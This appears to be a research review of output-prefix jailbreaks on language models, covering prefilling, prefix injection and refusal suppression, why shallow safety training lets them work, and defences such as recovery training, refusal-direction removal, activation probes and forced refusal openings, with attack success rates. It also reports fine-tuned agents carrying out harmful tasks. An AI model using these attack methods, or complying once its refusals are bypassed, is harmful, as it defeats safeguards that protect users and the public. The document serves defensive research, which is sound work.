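*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares asking a model for an agreeable opening with setting that opening for it. Asking succeeded on only 3–4% of requests with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Setting the opening while leaving the harmful request in the user's message succeeded on 48% with Llama-3-8B and 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the researchers attribute the low rate to a content filter. The paper's headline figure for setting the opening on Llama-3-8B is 69%, but its detailed results show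 that this figure comes from a variant that also removed the request from the user's message.

The two openings probably weren't equally persuasive, because the researchers asked the model for a stock phrase but, when they wrote the start of the reply themselves, used text that named the harmful task. If the openings had been equally persuasive, the figures of 4% and 48% would mean that Llama-3-8B wrote the requested opening about 8% of the time. Another of their tests allows a fairer comparison. The task-specific text succeeded on 2% of requests when they put it at the end of the user's message, compared with 48% when they put it at the start of the reply.

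Wang and colleagues say that asking works poorly because safety-trained models learn not to follow a prompt once they detect that it is malicious. If so, the premise that models will obey the instruction about form is wrong, because they don't treat that instruction separately from the harmful request. In the 2023 experiment by Wei and colleagues, prefix injection succeeded on 28% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Obedience may have declined since then, although the two studies used different requests, phrases and graders.

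### Conflicting objectives or missing examples

Researchers still use the original explanation. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, lists prefix injection and refusal suppression as attacks that exploit competing objectives. But the same failures could arise from a gap in the training data. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) notes that refusals in safety data consistently come within the first few tokens, so a model gets no practice at refusing later. If that is the main problem, developers may be able to fix it by adding examples of later refusals, without changing the training objective.

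Qi and colleagues explain that the gap arises because people who write example replies don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because it scores replies the model itself writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely opens any other way. With the invented probability of 0.001 used above, only about ten of every 10,000 practice replies would open agreeably. In theory, the training objective rewards a late refusal more than a harmful answer, but the model can't learn this from replies it almost never writes.

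Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that even a complete set of ordinary refusals teaches the model little about later tokens. Each training example raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02, $1 - p$ is 0.98, but if a later word already has a probability of 0.99, it is only 0.01. Training therefore mostly changes the opening of the refusal.

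Their formal proof assumes that these later probabilities are close to 1. In the models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5. The effect is still substantial at that level, but the proof then describes a tendency rather than what must happen in a real model. Bach and colleagues also attribute shallow alignment to weaker learning signals at later positions.

Lyu and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on different kinds of refusal example, using the same type of loss each time. After training on ordinary refusals, prefilling still succeeded on 75–84% of requests, depending on how much harmful text the researchers supplied. After training on replies that start harmfully and then refuse, it succeeded on 4–21%. This result counts against Wei and colleagues' view that the objective was more likely than the dataset to be the root cause, at least for prefilling.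 It isn't decisive, because this training had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and that penalty is part of the objective they meant.

When the researchers inserted a harmful phrase partway through a refusal, even the model trained to recover from bad starts went on to give harmful output in 18–34% of cases. Training on phrases inserted at random points cut this to 3–6%. The coverage of the training examples explains both results well, since each weakness shrank once the examples included it. Developers therefore have to anticipate where the next attack will come.

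Some evidence suggests that finishing a sentence coherently can conflict with refusing. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, gave models harmful requests that broke off mid-sentence. The models tended to finish the sentence, including the harmful content, before refusing. The researchers then trained Llama-3 to refuse abruptly, even where this made the text incoherent. The training worked well for one type of unfinished phrase but did little for most others, and several types absent from the training examples became more effective as attacks.

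Poor transfer to new phrases doesn't show which explanation is right, because gaps in the data would also cause it. A more informative result from Kim and colleagues is that the model improved more on complete requests than on unfinished ones, even though the training examples were all unfinished. They take this as a sign that refusing mid-sentence goes against the habit of writing coherently, which the model learned in pretraining.

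These findings are compatible if pretraining creates the tendency to continue and ordinary safety data do little to weaken it after the opening. Kwon's base-model experiment is the best evidence for that tendency, and the recovery training is the best evidence that developers can counteract it. The effect of safety training also doesn't have to be concentrated in the first few words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess each request before deciding whether to answer. It diverges from the version without this training throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision.

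There is much less direct evidence for the obedience premise. The best behavioural evidence is still the 2023 control in which Wei and colleagues inverted the refusal-suppression rules and the attack stopped working. Kim and colleagues found that telling a model not to stop made it write more harmful text before refusing an unfinished request. They also identified neurons that responded to this instruction, and amplifying those neurons made harmful continuations more common. These findings are only suggestive, because an instruction to keep going is not a rule against apologies. None of these studies traced what a rule against apologies does inside a model. Refusal suppression depends mainly on obedience, so why it works is less certain than why a planted opening works.

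## Defences and what they cost

Developers can defend a model through its training, by intervening while it writes, or by running separate software that checks requests and replies. Researchers have tested most of these defences on prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the reply. None of the defence studies described below gives separate results for prefix injection or refusal suppression, so judging how well the defences work against those two attacks requires some inference. Each defence can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests.

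### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed training on recovery examples so that safety training would affect more than the first few tokens of a reply. Each example joins a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training with 256 of these examples, using the loss

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

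The first term is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after the harmful beginning. It covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful part. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ and the model's answers $y'$ from before this training, which discourages changes to its ordinary behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. $k$ was 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

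Before the training, prefilling succeeded on 42–57% of requests, depending on how many tokens the researchers supplied. Afterwards, it succeeded on 3–5%. The model lost little of its usefulness. Its answers won 49.5% of the time in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

Qi and colleagues also tested optimized suffixes, which are strings that a program finds by trial and error and adds to the request, usually to make an agreeable opening likely. This attack resembles prefix injection more closely than prefilling does, because the model must still write the opening itself. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 36.5% to 18.4% on one benchmark and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another, but it still succeeded several times as often as prefilling.

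Recovery examples should help against prefix injection, since they make a refusal more likely after an agreeable opening. They may help less against refusal suppression, because they teach the model to return to a stock refusal, and the attacker's rules forbid that wording anywhere in the reply.

The protection also weakens as the harmful beginning gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports tests of a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to recover in this way. With 500 tokens of harmful text already in place, it refused 47–61% of requests, depending on the benchmark. That is far more than the original model's 0–1.3%, but far less than with short openings. The training didn't help against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt automatically. AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests to the trained model and 92% of requests to the original. The trained Gemma refused 12.8% of the harmless but alarming-sounding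 requests in the XSTest benchmark, slightly fewer than the original's 14.0%. On Llama 2, however, the same paper found that recovery training increased over-refusal.

### Changing the objective, the activations or the order

Later work has tried to make this training more general. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, combined recovery examples with a second term that targets the harmful answer itself:

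$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as the model's probability for the harmful answer falls below the frozen reference model's. Training therefore pushes the model away from its starting point on harmful answers but lets it stay close elsewhere. Another version gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot".

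On Llama-3-8B, recovery examples alone cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 7.1%. Adding the second term lowered it to 5.5%, and weighting the tokens lowered it to 3.4%. Most of the improvement came from the examples rather than the new objective, which fits the view that gaps in the training data are a large part of the problem. Neither change did much against multi-turn attacks, which succeeded on 52.1% of requests before training, 51.1% after recovery training and 44.7% with the weighted version. The model refused 40.9% of XSTest requests originally, 39.6% with recovery examples and 44.0% with the weighted version.

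Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, interfered with the model's activations during training. They took the average activations for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and used the result to find a "refusal direction". Adding this pattern to the activations makes a model refuse, and removing it stops the model refusing. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ now stands for the activations at one position, the removal is

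$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

During training, they removed the refusal direction at about a quarter of the layer-token combinations, chosen at random, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The idea is that many jailbreaks weaken this direction, so a model that can refuse without it should resist attacks it has never seen. The training also included recovery examples. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

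| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Recovery examples | Recovery examples and random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Hand-written jailbreak templates | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Optimized suffixes | 24.0% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Requests recast as code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 0.2% |

The hand-written templates are the closest available test of prefix injection and refusal suppression, because such templates often use similar instructions. For example, Wei and colleagues point out that the "DAN" role-play script specifies how the reply must begin. But Xie and colleagues report one figure for all the templates together. Llama 3 already resisted most of them, so the result for Mistral-7B is more informative. Before any defence, the templates succeeded on 82.8% of requests to Mistral-7B. Recovery examples reduced this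 to 10.1%, and adding random removal reduced it to 1.5%.

Random removal without recovery examples left Llama 3 vulnerable to prefilling, which still succeeded on 83.7% of requests. The full method generalized unevenly, and requests recast as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

With this defence, Llama 3 kept its score on a test of general knowledge and lost three percentage points on school mathematics, but its score for open-ended conversation fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Refusal training alone lowered the conversation score to 6.27, so much of the loss would occur with any kind of refusal training. The model also refused more harmless test requests as the amount of interference increased. It refused 20.0% with recovery examples alone, 28.5% at the chosen setting, and 49.5% when the researchers removed the direction everywhere.

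The order of training examples matters too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took models whose safety training had been removed and retrained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, counting a pair as easy if the model's own reply already resembled the safe one. After each stage, the current model became the new reference model.

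Compared with standard preference training on the same data, this reduced prefilling success from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi-1.5-9B. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero. The remaining success rates are well above those for recovery training, but the training data contained no refusals that followed a harmful beginning.

Updating the reference model also relaxes the pull towards the original model, which is part of the objective that Wei and colleagues blamed for jailbreaks. The improvement isn't clear support for their explanation, though, because the experiment doesn't single out the reference model as the cause. An older method that updated the reference but shuffled the examples within each stage did much less well on Qwen3, at 43.0%, which is close to the 44.6% for a method that kept the reference fixed and only controlled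 the order.

### Is training against known attacks enough?

Wei and colleagues were pessimistic about this approach. They found that GPT-4 and Claude remained vulnerable in 2023 even after their developers had updated them against known jailbreaks, and argued that the weakness might be inherent to existing safety training.

Recovery training does more than teach a model to recognize particular phrases, since it also weakened optimized suffixes that were not in the examples. But it barely affected attacks spread over several turns, and it did not stop half of the attacks that recast requests as code. Randomly removing the refusal direction during training is the best evidence that training can generalize further, because the researchers never trained on suffixes or code attacks. But the Mistral result is a reason not to assume that it always will.

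### Intervening while the model writes

A developer who runs the model can also check or alter its reply while the model is generating it. Chat software places a short marker, the assistant header, before each reply, and models learn to refuse immediately after this marker. *Any-Depth Alignment* therefore reinserted it partway through a reply, which often made the model stop and refuse, even after it had written harmful text.

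Two defences use this finding. The first, called rethinking, copies the conversation at regular intervals, inserts the header into the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. The second uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the inserted header, so the model doesn't have to write any more text. With 500 tokens of harmful text prefilled, Gemma-2-9B refused 79–94% of requests with rethinking and 99.7–100% with the probe.

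The probe also worked against attacks in the user's message. On Gemma, it reduced the average success of four automated attacks from over 50% to 2%. According to the researchers, a disguised request can be hard to tell from a harmless one before the reply starts, but the harm becomes clearer as the model writes its answer. That should also apply to prefix injection and refusal suppression. Rethinking may be weaker against refusal suppression, though, because unlike the probe, it depends on the model's wording. It needs the model to write a refusal while the attacker's rules against refusing are still in the conversation.

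Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is. A separate classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a reply of 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text can still reach the user before a check stops the reply.

Papers disagree about how often these checks interrupt harmless replies. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the probe flagged only 0.4% of harmless XSTest requests on Gemma-2-9B. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested both versions on newer models in *J-Anchor* and found much higher rates. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest requests refused with each defence, including their own.

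| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Rethinking | 40.8% | 37.6% | 48.0% |
| Probe | 8.4% | 60.4% | 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 7.6% | 16.0% | 6.4% |

Part of the gap may come from how the two papers count refusals. The original paper counts a refusal when one of its checks raises an alarm, which explains how the probe's figure could be lower than Gemma's 14.0% refusal rate without it. Yang and colleagues used a separate model to grade the final replies. They were also testing a rival to their own method, on models its inventors had not tuned it for. XSTest figures from different papers are hard to compare in any case, because undefended models of similar size score from 6% to 41%.

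J-Anchor restores a weakened refusal signal. Yang and colleagues tracked signals of harmfulness and refusal as a model read a prefilled opening. Both faded, but refusal faded faster, until it was no stronger than for a harmless request. J-Anchor records both signals just before the reply begins and uses them to set a target. If the request looks risky, it compares the refusal signal with the target at each token and adds back what is missing.

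On the three models in the table, J-Anchor cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54–89% to at most 3.8%. With 500 tokens prefilled, the rate fell from 83–94% to at most 2.5%. J-Anchor protected a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, less well against 500-token prefills, which still succeeded 11.5% of the time on the only benchmark reported for all four models. Over-refusal rose by up to four percentage points on XSTest and by up to about five on a second set of harmless requests.

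Some of the effect may not come from restoring refusal. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions reduced prefilling success to 0.3%, so almost any disturbance was enough to stop the attack on that model. On the other models, prefilling still succeeded 35–50% of the time with random directions.

Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor only against prefilling, and the results may not carry over to prefix injection and refusal suppression. J-Anchor takes its target from the model's state at the end of the request. Because these attacks are part of the request, they can weaken the refusal signal before J-Anchor records it. The separate harmfulness signal might still keep the target high enough, but that needs testing.

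### Forcing a refusal opening

A developer can also use the attacker's method as a defence by prefilling the start of a refusal. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using a web browser or running code. Training Llama-3.1-8B to do such tasks had made it much less likely to refuse harmful ones.

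Making every reply begin with "I can't" reduced the share of harmful web tasks that the agent carried out from 76.2% to 0%, but it also reduced the agent's success on harmless web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. The trade-off was worse for agents that write code. Their success on harmless tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%, and they still carried out 48.1% of the harmful tasks, down from 63.4%.

Hahm and colleagues then had a language model propose other openings and kept those that did best on both harmful and harmless tasks. Across their models, the selected openings raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on harmful web tasks and 45 on harmful coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points. The position of the text mattered, as it does for attackers. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks with an optimized opening, but only 14.3% with text optimized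 for the end of the user's message.

This defence targets harmful tasks given to an agent rather than jailbreaks. A user's instruction to open with an agreeable phrase would conflict with the opening that the defence forces, and the researchers did not test which would prevail.

### Checks outside the model

Prefilling cannot affect a classifier that reads only the user's request, because the attacker adds text after the request. It also cannot affect the probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which reads the model's activations at the end of the request. In the main test, the probe flagged every harmful request and no ordinary harmless ones.

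The probe did less well on unfamiliar wording. It flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and its average score for harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.49 when they came from a different source. Training it on more varied harmful requests made it more sensitive but raised its false alarm rate from 12% to 64%.

Prefix injection and refusal suppression may have little effect by themselves on a classifier that reads the prompt and only outputs a score. They change the text it reads but leave the harmful request in plain view. Prefix injection asks for a reply that begins agreeably, and refusal suppression asks for one without an apology, but the classifier doesn't write a reply. Combining these attacks with an encoding such as Base64 is a more serious problem, because a classifier can't judge a request it can't decode.

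Wei and colleagues argue for safety-capability parity, the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter with only the abilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, would have missed the Base64 requests that GPT-4 could answer.

A safeguard can match the model it protects without being as large. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* is tiny, but it reads the model's activations, so it can use what the model has already computed about the text. On Gemma-2-9B with long prefilled openings, it did slightly better than Meta's Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian, two classifiers roughly the size of the model. Llama Guard caught 91–95% of the attacks and Granite Guardian caught 96–99.6%. Llama Guard also flagged 13.2% of the questions in a general-knowledge exam, but only 1.3% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

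A large classifier is also not enough if it was trained on the wrong material. Hahm and colleagues tried two chat classifiers with their Llama coding agent, and with either one the combined system refused only 12.2% of harmful tasks. With a selected opening and no classifier, the agent refused 35.6%. Adding one of the classifiers, WildGuard, to the opening raised this to 39.1% without any further loss on harmless tasks, so the two layers caught partly different cases.

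A company that offers its model over the internet can also refuse to accept prefilled replies. Hahm and colleagues could not set the opening of replies from GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they put their text in the user's message. Where providers allow prefilling, it can weaken refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. Reinserting the header brought refusals above 95%, even after an opening of 500 tokens. A ban on prefilling does not stop prefix injection or refusal suppression, because an attacker can carry out both in an ordinary chat message.

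### Open-weight models

None of these outer layers protects a model that people can download, because whoever runs it can leave out the classifier and switch off the checks. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this limit and recommends its method for models that stay on the operator's servers.

Training is the only one of these defences that stays with the model when its weights are copied, but users can undo it with further training. Qi and colleagues raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with six training steps on 100 harmful examples. Their recovery-trained model held up better in several cases but remained vulnerable to such training. Users can also undo the defence accidentally. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 50 steps of training on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate from 90% to 10% in tests with 100 harmful tokens prefilled.

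Someone with the weights can also remove the refusal direction while the model runs. Training with random removal of this direction reduced Llama 3's harmful answers under this attack from 92.5% to 0.2%, but Xie and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded on 36.9% of requests with Llama 2.
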